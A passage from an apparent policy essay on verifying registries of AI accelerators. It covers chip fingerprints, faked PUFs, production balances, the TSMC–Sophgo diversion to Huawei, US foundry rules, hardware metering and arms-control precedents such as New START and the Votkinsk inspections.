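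They solved this by using a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. The inspector sends a design for a new racing circuit, built from 128 of the chip's 1,428 available logic elements, and the chip sets it up in about 25 seconds. There are about 5 × 10<sup>185</sup> ways to choose the elements, so the owner can't build and study them all beforehand. Tee and Happel suggest that inspectors could do something similar for GPUs, which can't be rewired, by developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret until they are needed. The inspectors would also have to run the secret programs at enrollment, without letting the owner or chipmaker copy them.

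Another way to avoid the secret list is to turn the fingerprint into a device key. The usual tool is a fuzzy extractor, a procedure that recovers the same secret from slightly different readings. In a simple version, the chip picks a random secret, repeats each bit 15 times and XORs the result with its SRAM pattern. The output, called helper data, can be stored publicly. Later, the chip XORs the helper data with a new reading, which gives 15 copies of each bit with a few errors, and takes a majority vote to recover the bit.

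If 5 percent of the SRAM bits have changed, each vote has about a 2 in 10 million chance of being wrong, so recovering a 128-bit secret fails about once in 40,000 readings. Real systems use more efficient codes and pass the result through a hash function because the raw SRAM pattern isn't perfectly random.

The chip can derive a key pair from the secret, so the registry needs to hold only the public key. The inspector then sees only a signature, not the fingerprint itself. If an attacker extracts the secret while the chip is in use, a decoy can sign with it as with any other stolen key.

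### Temperature, aging and re-enrollment

Zeinzinger and colleagues point out that the temperature itself matters less than its difference from the temperature at enrollment. A test house may measure an accelerator while it is running hot, and an inspector may measure it just after switching it on in a cold room. The registry should therefore record the conditions of each measurement, and measuring each chip in several conditions would be better still.

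The GPU measurements have the same weakness. Alpay and Başaran ran an L40 at full load for an hour and found that each unit's average time barely changed, but the finer details did. A program they had trained on data from an idle GPU to recognize which unit had produced a reading was right only 8.5 percent of the time under load. After they trained it on data from a loaded GPU, it was right 91.4 percent of the time. Tee and Happel haven't yet tested whether their fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use.

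Transistors also change slowly as they age. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ways to make chips last longer, says that several aging mechanisms make PUFs less reliable. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a method that uses only the steadiest memory cells, which reduced the share of changed bits to 1 percent at 25 °C and 1.33 percent between 40 and 80 °C. The share was 1.67 percent after the chips had run for five hours, but an accelerator may run for five years.

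To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a new chip's 256-bit fingerprint differs from its reference value in 13 bits, and that aging changes four more each year. After seven years, the fingerprint will differ in about 41 bits and start to fail a check that allows at most 40. Inspectors could prevent this by re-enrolling the chip whenever it passes, replacing the reference value with the new reading.

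Repeated re-enrollment is also risky because small changes add up. If each new reading may differ from the last by up to 40 bits, four inspections can move the record 160 bits from the original, which is more than the usual distance between two different chips. A programmable device could use this to turn one chip's entry into another's in steps that each look like normal aging. The registry can prevent this by keeping the original reference value and limiting the total drift from it.

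Before changing the record of a chip that fails the threshold, the inspector should ask for a signature from the chip's device key, test the chip's type, and, if possible, compare a photograph of the package with the one from enrollment. An owner who has installed decoys would probably say that his chips have aged, and re-enrolling them without these checks would record the decoys as genuine.

Re-enrollment can also repair the damage if someone steals the challenge list, since inspectors can measure the chip's responses to new challenges. They need the chip in front of them to do this. Over a network, a decoy with the stolen answers could pass the old challenges, then respond to the new ones with false answers, which would become the official reference.

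### When the manufacturer fakes the fingerprint

Research on fingerprints often assumes that enrollment is honest. Imam and colleagues describe enrollment as taking place in a completely secure environment, and Swift assumes that the attacker is absent and that the reference value is correct. A dishonest manufacturer can defeat enrollment without being present, by building a chip that only appears to have a fingerprint.

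van Dijk and Rührmair, in *Protocol Attacks on Advanced PUF Protocols and Countermeasures*, call such a device a "bad PUF". Instead of measuring anything physical, the circuit calculates each response *r* from the challenge *c* and a secret number *s*:

*r* = *g*ₛ(*c*)

Here *g* is a pseudorandom function, which produces output that looks random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. The manufacturer gives each chip a different *s*, so no two chips seem alike, and the circuit can flip a few bits at random to imitate noise. The chip then enrolls normally and passes every later inspection. A decoy with the same *s* passes too. The owner of our 10,000-chip data center would need only 500 such numbers from the manufacturer, and the registry would still contain no errors.

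Plaga and Koob (2012), in *A formal definition and a new security mechanism of physical unclonable functions*, make the same point with a keyed hash function. Some researchers had asked that even a PUF's manufacturer be unable to make two alike. Plaga and Koob reply that this would hardly improve security, because a malicious manufacturer could sell simulated PUFs instead.

Joint key generation protects a device key by adding an outsider's random number to the chip's secret. This doesn't work for a fingerprint, which is supposed to be fixed before any outsider is involved. A random challenge doesn't help either, because anyone who knows *s* can answer it.

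Van Dijk and Rührmair describe a genuine PUF with a hidden memory that records every challenge and reveals the list when it receives a special input. An accelerator with such a memory could record the challenges from its own enrollment. The owner could then have the genuine chip answer them all, load the answers into a decoy and move the chip, without stealing the registry's list. Even the 43,800 challenges for hourly checks would take only about 350 kilobytes at 64 bits each.

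*Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions* (Abecasis, Mateus and Vlachou, 2025) considers PUFs that exchange messages with their maker after someone else takes possession of them. Inspectors could block these messages by shielding the chip during the test.

Rührmair and van Dijk say in *PUFs in Security Protocols* that simple identification seems less affected by bad PUFs than more elaborate uses, such as two parties exchanging secrets. That is reasonable for bank cards, because the bank that orders the cards also checks them and has no reason to cheat itself. It doesn't hold for a treaty in which one state controls the chipmaker and another checks the chips.

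A manufacturer might even be able to copy a physical structure. In *Clones of the Unclonable*, Marakis, Rührmair and colleagues (2022) worked with optical PUFs, tiny objects that scatter laser light into a complicated pattern of bright and dark spots. They used a computer to position 2,000 rods at random inside a cube 15 micrometers wide, 3D-printed 99 copies, and analyzed the 63 that were not visibly damaged.

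The light patterns of different copies were strongly correlated, typically about 77 percent and at best 87 percent. After converting the patterns to bits, Marakis and colleagues found that copies differed in 30 percent of their bits on average, while unrelated objects differed in 48 percent. A threshold of 40 percent separated the two groups completely, so an inspector using it would accept any of the copies as the original. In earlier work by other researchers, two readings of a single optical PUF had differed in about 25 percent of their bits, so a much stricter threshold would have rejected some genuine objects.

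Outsiders still can't make the copies because, unlike the manufacturer, they don't have the design file and would have to map the inside of the cube. Marakis and colleagues estimate that X-ray methods have errors of about 10 percent in the property that matters, while errors below 1 percent noticeably change the light pattern.

The experiment shows that a manufacturer can duplicate a structure that it designed itself, which is easier than reproducing accidental differences between billions of transistors. The researchers made near-identical copies only within a single production run, because the laser power, printing speed and age of the polymer all had to match, so a manufacturer that wanted a duplicate would have to make it at the same time as the original. A fingerprint with only 5 percent noise would allow a threshold strict enough to reject copies that differ in 30 percent of their bits.

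### Making a fake harder

A fingerprint is harder to fake if it comes from circuits that the chip needs anyway. A dedicated PUF is a small block that a manufacturer can replace with a circuit that computes the responses from a secret number, whereas the counter race and the cache timings come from the circuits that run AI models. A manufacturer could still write firmware that recognizes the test and returns prepared answers, but this is harder if the inspectors use programs the manufacturer hasn't seen.

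Such measurements don't need special access to the machine. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPUs with identical hardware and software from within a web browser, and can also detect a GPU that reports a false model name. Other signals reveal only the model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the small rounding differences that build up in long calculations, which are the same for every GPU of a given model. This would expose a cheaper decoy, but not another H200 substituted for the registered one.

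Inspectors could also combine several measurements. If a fake had a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three unrelated tests, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all three. But a manufacturer that controls the firmware might defeat every software test in the same way, so at least one measurement should come from outside the chip, such as an independent photograph of the package's surface grain.

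Van Dijk and Rührmair propose a "certifiable" PUF, whose holder could verify that the manufacturer built it honestly and that nobody has modified it since. They describe this as an open problem. Opening the device isn't a practical substitute in their setting, because it destroys even an honest PUF and might miss a well-hidden fake.

The first objection matters much less for a chip registry, because a bank customer has only one card, while a registry with 100,000 accelerators can spare a few dozen. Inspectors could choose chips at random after enrollment, so that the manufacturer couldn't prepare genuine ones for them. They could then open the chips and look for a fingerprint circuit that calculates its answers or for memory with no declared purpose. They would have to open enough chips to have a good chance of finding a rare fake.

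The second objection is more serious because, as Baker and colleagues noted, comparing a finished chip with its published design is still an open research problem. An easier test is to heat some of the chips before opening them and measure the noise in their fingerprints. A real SRAM fingerprint gets noisier as the chip moves away from its enrollment temperature, so one that stays equally noisy from 10 °C to 50 °C deserves a closer look. The manufacturer could imitate this change in noise too by connecting the fake to a temperature sensor, but would then have more circuitry to hide.

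## Finding chips that were never registered

Key and fingerprint checks start from a registry entry, so they can't find a chip that was never registered. Testing the registered chips more thoroughly doesn't help. If a registry has 420,000 entries and inspectors find all 420,000 chips, genuine and in place, they would get the same result even if the foundry had made 438,000, so the result is not evidence that the registry is complete. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists the burden of proving a negative among the difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

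To find unregistered chips, inspectors need evidence that would look different if such chips existed. One source is chips that surface by accident, in customs seizures or secondhand sales. If 300 turned up and all had registry entries, the rule of thumb from the fingerprint tests suggests that no more than about 1 percent of the chips in such places are unregistered. But a chip in a secret data center will never reach a resale site, so this sample can't reveal the chips that matter most under a treaty. The other source is a count made at the factory, from records that the registry's keepers don't write.

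### A production balance

The simplest count compares the foundry's output with the number of registry entries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 dies, and declares a yield (the share of dies that work) of 70 percent. The expected number of good dies is

*G* = *W* · *n* · *y* = 10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000

where *W* is the number of wafers, *n* the number of dies on each and *y* the yield. A registry with 420,000 entries looks complete. But if inspectors know the yield only to within 3 percentage points, the true output could be anywhere from 402,000 to 438,000. The foundry could have made 18,000 more good dies than the registry lists without contradicting anything it declared, which is 36 times the 500 chips that our data-center owner wanted to move.

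Luck explains very little of this gap. If each die had an independent 70 percent chance of working, the number of working dies would usually fall within about 700 of 420,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from inspectors not knowing whether the true yield is 70 percent or 73. Yields also rise as engineers improve a process, so a foundry can hide dies by continuing to quote last year's yield.

The same 3 points matter more when the yield is low. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, had a yield of only about 20 percent and made about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's Ascend dies. If SMIC used all those wafers for Ascends, 3 points of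 yield would equal 48,000 dies a month, or 15 percent of its good output, compared with about 4 percent in the invented example. SemiAnalysis also notes that small gains in yield would give SMIC many more dies from the same share of its wafers.

An error in the wafer count also matters, though accidental errors should be small. Each wafer carries about 42 good dies, so a foundry could get 500 extra chips by hiding only 12 wafers out of 10,000.

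### Test logs, packaging records and memory deliveries

Inspectors can use the wafer-test logs, which record a result for every die, instead of the declared yield. In the example, the logs should show 420,000 passes and 180,000 failures. The foundry can falsify them by recording good dies as failures, so inspectors need to retest some of the rejects. If 18,000 of the 180,000 rejects were good, a random sample of 30 would include at least one good die about 96 percent of the time. If inspectors retested 1,000 rejects chosen at random and found them all broken, they could be fairly confident that no more than 0.3 percent of the rejects, or about 540 dies, were good.

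This works only if all 180,000 rejects are still there. A foundry could remove the good dies and replace them with scrap from before the inspections began, so inspectors should destroy rejects once they have counted them. The foundry could also replace them with broken dies from unreported wafers, but if it can hide whole wafers, it doesn't need to take good dies from the rejects. Inspectors could check the wafer count against purchases of blank wafers and the logs of the lithography machines, which print the circuits. To hide wafers, the foundry would then have to buy blanks through another company and edit the machines' logs.

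Some good dies also become other products. CSIS reports that Nvidia made the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market, by blowing fuses that slowed the A100's connections to other chips. If a registry covered only the faster model, someone could claim that missing dies had become the slower model, so the balance needs to list each product made from the same die.

Packaging records show whether the good dies arrived at the packaging line and how many became working accelerators. A test house could falsify these records by reporting good packages as failures, which is easier to hide when many packages really do fail. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators survived packaging. At that rate, inspectors in our example would have 105,000 failed packages to check, compared with 21,000 if only 5 percent failed. A cheater could also send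 dies to a packaging company that nobody inspects.

High-bandwidth memory gives a check from outside the foundry, since only a few companies make it. An H100 uses five stacks, so 18,000 extra accelerators of that type would need 90,000 extra stacks. Inspectors would have to account for stocks as well as deliveries:

stacks used = opening stock + deliveries − scrap − closing stock

A buyer can understate its opening stock by hiding a stockpile, or its deliveries by ordering through a shell company. Huawei may have done both. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stored enough memory for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies. The US plan to restrict these sales leaked in August 2024, but the restrictions didn't take effect until December, which gave Huawei time to buy legally.

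| Record | Hidden chips it could miss in the example | How someone could falsify it | Check on the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared yield, known to within 3 points | 18,000 dies | Quote an old or invented yield | Read the test logs |
| Test logs, with 1,000 rejects retested and all broken | About 540 dies | Swap good rejects for old scrap; hide whole wafers | Destroy counted rejects; compare wafer purchases and machine logs |
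| Packaging records with 5 percent failures, 300 of them retested and all broken | About 210 packages, on the inspected line only | Package dies somewhere else | Compare dies shipped with dies received |
| Memory records accurate to 1 percent | 4,200 finished accelerators | Hide a stockpile; order through a shell company | Compare the memory makers' sales with the buyers' records |

A finished accelerator needs both a die and memory, so the tighter of the die and memory counts limits how many accelerators can be built, wherever they are packaged. Bare dies don't need memory until packaging, so someone who hid 18,000 of them could store them for years without leaving any trace in the memory records.

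### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

The most important known failure of production records concerned the customer's identity, not the number of chips. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made a very large number of dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators because Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered them as its own products. A letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), says that TSMC produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo and calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

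Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million dies, while SemiAnalysis estimates more than 2.9 million. The estimates may differ partly because one counts all dies and the other only working ones. At 80 dies to a wafer, 2 million dies would fill at least 25,000 wafers and 2.9 million at least 36,000, and more if many of the dies failed. An Ascend 910C combines two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million accelerators, or about 750,000 after losses in packaging.

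TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, discovered the scheme in 2024 when it took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that a year later TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Moolenaar's letter says that TSMC could have to pay a $1 billion penalty, and that it has stopped working with other companies that aroused similar suspicions.

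A production balance would have found nothing wrong at TSMC, which had no reason to miscount wafers that a customer had paid for. If TSMC had enrolled every die at wafer test, the registry would have held more than 2 million accurate identifiers, all under the wrong customer. The registry would still have helped afterwards, because a fused number read from the opened Ascend would have led to Sophgo's order. To catch the diversion sooner, inspectors would have had to extend the balance to Sophgo and ask what had become of the dies. Sophgo would have had to show them all in products, storage or scrap, and a request to see a few dozen at random would probably have exposed the diversion.

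Tom's Hardware says the chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had originally made, so TSMC also had a clue of its own. A foundry could compare each new design with those it has made for customers that are now banned. But contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design files, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the files anyway, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote to prevent a repeat.

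### The US rules on foundries and test houses

Before 2025, BIS asked foundries to be suspicious of any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export limits. A customer could order a die just below the threshold and pay another company to package it into something more powerful.

The January 2025 rule usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires foundries and test houses to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip, which needs a license for export to any country. Moolenaar's letter says that the presumption covers chips made on processes of 14 or 16 nanometers and below. The presumption can be overcome if the chipmaker is on an approved list, if it meets criteria that make it "authorized", or if an approved test house confirms the chip's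 technical details. BIS chose to rely on facts that are easy to verify. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the test house. Foundries also file quarterly reports, and there are vetting forms for authorized chipmakers, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

The reports and forms would give a registry something like the customer's half of the production balance. They are weaker than a full balance because they focus on who the customer is before the sale, and much less on where the dies go afterwards. CSIS warns that a company on the approved list might be tempted to pass dies on to Huawei. Such a company's paperwork would be in order, as Sophgo's presumably was.

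The rule's legal basis was also uncertain for more than a year. It depended on a worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule. Warren wrote in July 2026 that this had brought back the conditions that let Huawei divert its dies. Moolenaar was less sure, and in August he asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. He added that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it.

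BIS changed the rules again on November 19, 2026. The new rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption for foundries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also narrows the ways around that presumption for chipmakers that are neither approved nor authorized. Which ways remain depends on where the chipmaker or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering through paper companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Front companies conceal who their parent is, so a headquarters rule works only if the foundry can find out.

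### Hardware metering

Chipmakers worry about a different problem, called overproduction, in which the foundry makes more chips than they ordered and sells the rest. Hardware metering prevents the extra chips from working. The chip leaves the production line locked, and only the chipmaker can unlock it. A simple version has four steps:

1. When the chip first powers up, it creates a device key and sends out the public half.
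2. The test house forwards the public key to the chipmaker.
3. The chipmaker records the key in the registry, signs it and returns the signature.
4. The chip checks the signature against the chipmaker's public key, which is part of its circuitry, and starts working only if the two match.

Each chip needs its own signature to work, so the chipmaker can count the working chips by counting the signatures it has issued. In the example, a foundry that made 438,000 good dies for an order of 420,000 could request 420,000 signatures and have 18,000 useless chips left over, or request 438,000, which the chipmaker would notice. With metering, the chipmaker doesn't need to know how many dies worked, only how many it has unlocked. Chips stolen on the way to the test house are useless too.

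A foundry could request 18,000 extra signatures and claim that they replace chips that failed after unlocking. The chipmaker can ask for the failed chips before it signs any more. The foundry could also alter the design so that the chip works without a signature. Scrambling some of the circuits, as in CITADEL, makes this harder because removing the lock no longer leaves a working chip. However, CITADEL uses a single unlocking sequence, which could leak.

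Test engineers also need to check whether a locked chip works before anyone pays to package it, so the lock has to allow a test mode. The chipmaker must make sure nobody can run useful calculations in that mode.

Metering protects the chipmaker from the foundry, but if the chipmaker is the suspect, metering gives it the power that inspectors would want to take away. It could sign 18,000 extra keys, leave them out of the registry and ship working chips, and its own log would be the only count. A lock would not have helped in the Huawei case, because the company that placed the order would have held the key to unlock the dies.

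A treaty could require each chip to have two signatures before it works, one from the chipmaker and one from an international body that keeps its own log. Every working chip would then appear in a count that the chipmaker doesn't control. But the chipmaker would still design the circuit that checks the signatures, and could build in a secret way to bypass it. Inspectors would have to find the bypass in the finished silicon, the same unsolved problem they face with fake fingerprints.

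### Chips made before the registry began

Metering and production balances don't cover chips that left the factory before counting began. Past output is harder to count than current output, because foundries have discarded the rejects and may have discarded the logs too. Sales records are the best starting point. For recent Nvidia chips there should also be a list of certified keys, since every H100 received a key at production.

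As an invented example, suppose chipmakers sold 5 million accelerators before the registry opened, and owners register 4.6 million of them and prove that they scrapped another 100,000. The remaining 300,000 may be broken, missing from their owners' records, smuggled or hidden. Sales figures can't show which, but they can show inspectors where to look. If one distributor sold 40,000 of the missing chips, inspectors should start with its customers.

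Owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason not to register them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China for about a year. CSIS noted that if DeepSeek had used H100s, saying so would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. It also cited SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 H100s. A census would probably miss most such chips unless owners could register them without punishment. An amnesty would be cheaper than finding the chips one at a time, though governments that have spent years on enforcement may dislike the idea.

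Physical inspection could fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, without new technology. This works only for sites that inspectors know about.

Someone caught with an unlisted chip could claim that it was made before the registry opened. The number fused into the chip is a good test of this claim, because it often identifies the production lot, and the foundry can say when it processed that lot. The cutoff should depend on when the die was made, not when the accelerator was finished, because a company could otherwise package stockpiled dies years later and dispute whether the products were old or new. A foundry that was helping the cheat could fuse old lot numbers into new dies, so inspectors should obtain the list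 of old lots on the registry's first day, before anyone has a reason to add to it.

Chips matter less as they wear out and newer ones outperform them. If a fifth of the 300,000 missing chips dropped out of use each year, about 123,000 would remain after four years. That is still enough to run a large secret project, so waiting is a poor plan for a treaty meant to take effect soon.

### Proposals to monitor production

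Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips and their supply chain instead of trying to detect secret data centers. A secret data center may be hard to find, and developers may learn to spread training across many small sites. But only a few companies can make advanced chips. Making them requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart also point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would reduce the number of governments that have to cooperate.

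Whistleblower programs and interviews could test claims about chip production without relying on any record, and they are considered likely to be effective. A foundry that wanted to hide 1,000 wafers would have to involve the people who run the machines, the test floor and the shipping dock, but it might need only a handful of people to hide 12.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines mechanisms drawn mostly from Scher and Thiergart into a system for pausing large training runs. The system would track key materials and equipment, keep a global registry of chips, document each transfer and limit how many chips manufacturers may produce. A production limit makes the balance more important, because a foundry capped at 420,000 chips would gain directly from understating its yield. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of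 the mechanisms, particularly changes to hardware, aren't ready to use.

Counting a factory's chipmaking machines gives only a rough upper limit on its output. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough lithography equipment for 85,000 wafers a month across its advanced lines, but was making about 20,000 at 7 nanometers. Shortages of other tools, such as those for etching and inspection, limited its production. An inspector who relied on the lithography machines alone could have overestimated output several times over, or missed a large increase when the other tools arrived. Monitoring the wafers is more precise, but requires a government to let inspectors into the factory.

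Cost is the easier objection to answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 resident inspectors cost $30 million a year and that the foundry's 420,000 accelerators sell for $25,000 each. The inspectors would cost about 0.3 percent of the chips' value. Production delays could cost far more, as could rules that also cover chips for phones and other ordinary products. Inspectors could reduce these costs by focusing on dies meant for packages with large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. The ETNews article reports fears that the November 2026 rule will hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies.

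Companies also worry that monitoring will drive away customers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers may turn to suppliers they see as more neutral because of a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips. A national monitoring scheme could have the same effect, but an international one that covered every major foundry would leave buyers with fewer alternative suppliers.

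Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because a production balance needs the numbers that foundries guard most closely. A competitor who learned TSMC's yield on a new process could work out its costs. Governments may similarly worry that the openness needed to prove compliance makes their countries less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff.

Cryptography can help with part of this. Suppose a foundry ships *a* dies and a packaging company receives *b*. Inspectors want to know whether *a* = *b* but don't need either number. Each company publishes a sealed version of its count, called a commitment:

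*C*₁ = *aG* + *rH* and *C*₂ = *bG* + *sH*

Here *G* and *H* are fixed points on an elliptic curve, and *r* and *s* are random numbers that hide the counts. As long as nobody knows how *G* and *H* are related, neither company can change its count later. Subtracting one commitment from the other gives

*C*₁ − *C*₂ = (*a* − *b*)*G* + (*r* − *s*)*H*

If the counts are equal, the first term disappears. The companies then reveal only *r* − *s*, and inspectors confirm that the remainder equals (*r* − *s*)*H* without learning how many dies changed hands.

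The calculation shows that the two companies' records agree, but both could have entered the same false number. Someone still has to count the wafers and retest the rejects, and will learn a good deal about the yield by doing so. The foundry could accept resident inspectors who never work for a competitor and who report only whether the totals match. A state that feared espionage might refuse even that, and inspectors would then have to rely on memory sales, wafer purchases and opened products. Many more chips could then go missing without being detected.

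## How arms control sets and checks a baseline

The United States and the Soviet Union had little reason to trust each other, but from the late 1980s they signed treaties in which each side listed its missiles. Only the owner of a missile force knows where all of it is, so the inspected party has to write the first list. Arms controllers call this list a baseline declaration. It is correct if every item on it exists and matches its description, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed places, but they need evidence from elsewhere to check completeness.

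The National Research Council, in *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), distinguished four levels of detail for declaring nuclear warheads. Chips have an equivalent for each:

| Level | Declaration of warheads | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total number, now and in each past year | Total number of accelerators made and held |
| 2 | Number of each type, by status | Number of each model in use, in storage or scrapped |
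| 3 | Number of each type at each facility | Number of each model at each data center |
| 4 | Serial number, type, status and location of every warhead | Identifier, model, status and location of every chip |

A chip registry is a level 4 declaration. The United States and Russia have never formally exchanged even a level 1 declaration for warheads. In 1995 the United States proposed a confidential exchange of totals, but Russia declined to discuss the draft, according to the National Research Council. The two countries did reach level 4 for missiles, which are larger and harder to hide.

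### An identifier for every missile

START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, required an identifier on each intercontinental missile built for a mobile launcher, because those were the easiest to move and hide. New START, which took effect in February 2011, extended the requirement to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. Each side gave every item a unique string of letters and digits and listed it in a database with its type and base. The two sides exchanged the full data every six months and notified each other of changes in between.

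Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing, and the host then had an hour to stop moving missiles off it. At a base with deployed missiles, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, compared its identifier with the database and counted the objects on its front end, which the host could keep covered.

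The host committed itself to figures for all the missiles before the inspectors picked one, so each random check tested the whole list. If the inspectors had picked first, the host would have needed an accurate record for only that missile. Suppose 50 of a state's 500 missiles carried more warheads than it had declared. Ten random checks in a year would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of finding at least one of them, and 20 checks over two years would have an 88 percent chance.

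The identifiers were weak because the owner applied them with its own technology, and nothing physical stopped it from putting the same number on two missiles. But a missile weighs tens of tonnes, satellites watched the bases, and every transfer required a notification, so the owner would have had to keep the second missile hidden for years.

By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its data in response. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, ending the legal limits, the right to inspect and the duty to exchange data.

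Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Moscow had offered to keep New START's limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September.

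The identifiers are presumably still on the missiles. If the two countries signed a new treaty, inspectors could compare them with the last full data both sides exchanged, from September 2022, and ask about every missile that had appeared or disappeared since. They would have to rely on Russia's account of what its factories had built in the meantime.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

For 21 years American inspectors checked the output of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had banned a class of ground-launched missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk plant had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a first stage that looked much like the SS-20's. From 1988 up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. Soviet inspectors lived beside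 a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

The inspectors were not allowed to enter the factory. They patrolled its perimeter and measured vehicles at the gate, and if one was big enough to hold a banned missile, they could check its load. They could also have the host open a few missile canisters each year. In 1990 the Americans added CargoScan, a machine that X-rayed the part of the missile where an SS-20 would differ from an SS-25, without opening the canister. That March, during a dispute over how to run the machine, the Soviets shipped missiles out without X-rays. The two governments settled the dispute, but the episode showed that the inspectors could report a missile leaving without its check but could not stop it.

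INF inspections ended on May 31, 2001 (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, 2024). START I let American inspectors stay at the Votkinsk missile plant until December 2009 and read the identifiers on mobile missiles as they came out. This is the nearest precedent for enrolling chips at manufacture, because a rival's inspectors recorded the missiles at the factory exit, before they reached any base. Anyone who wanted to hide a missile from Votkinsk had to get it past the inspectors first. New START replaced the resident inspectors with a requirement that Russia give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the plant.

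Monitoring one factory's gate gives no information about other factories. Pomper and colleagues recount that Russia later broke the INF Treaty with a missile called the 9M729, and that the United States withdrew in August 2019. A different company, Novator in Yekaterinburg, made the missile, so even a permanent team at Votkinsk would have missed it.

### Tags with two sets of images

An owner can copy a painted number, so American laboratories looked for a tag that even the owner couldn't reproduce. Sandia National Laboratories developed one, the reflective particle tag, in the years around the START I negotiations. A technician spreads clear resin containing tiny flakes of hematite, a shiny mineral, on the missile's surface, and the flakes set at random angles. A reading device lights the patch from several directions in turn and photographs the glints. Different flakes shine under each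 light, so a forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of a great many flakes. A flat photograph of the tag would fail because its glints wouldn't change with the direction of the light.

The tag is a physical fingerprint that the inspectors add themselves, which avoids the problem of a manufacturer faking the fingerprint circuit. The inspectors can bring their own resin and choose the spot. Both sides take the first images together, and each keeps a copy. If only the host had the images, it could replace one with an image of another missile's tag, and if only the inspectors had them, they could alter one and accuse an honest host of cheating. With two copies, the sides can detect a change to either by comparing them.

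The comparison would show that someone had altered an image, but not who. To make that possible to determine, both sides could sign a hash of each image on the day they took it, so that only the original would match the signed hash.

START I did not use these tags, and its negotiators settled for the owner's own numbers. A particle tag also has two limits that would apply to chips. First, it identifies the surface under the resin, so someone who can lift the patch intact, or unscrew the panel that carries it, can move the identity to another object. Second, it shows only that an object is the same one inspectors tagged, so they need separate evidence that it was a real missile and not a dummy when they tagged it.

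### Was the first warhead real?

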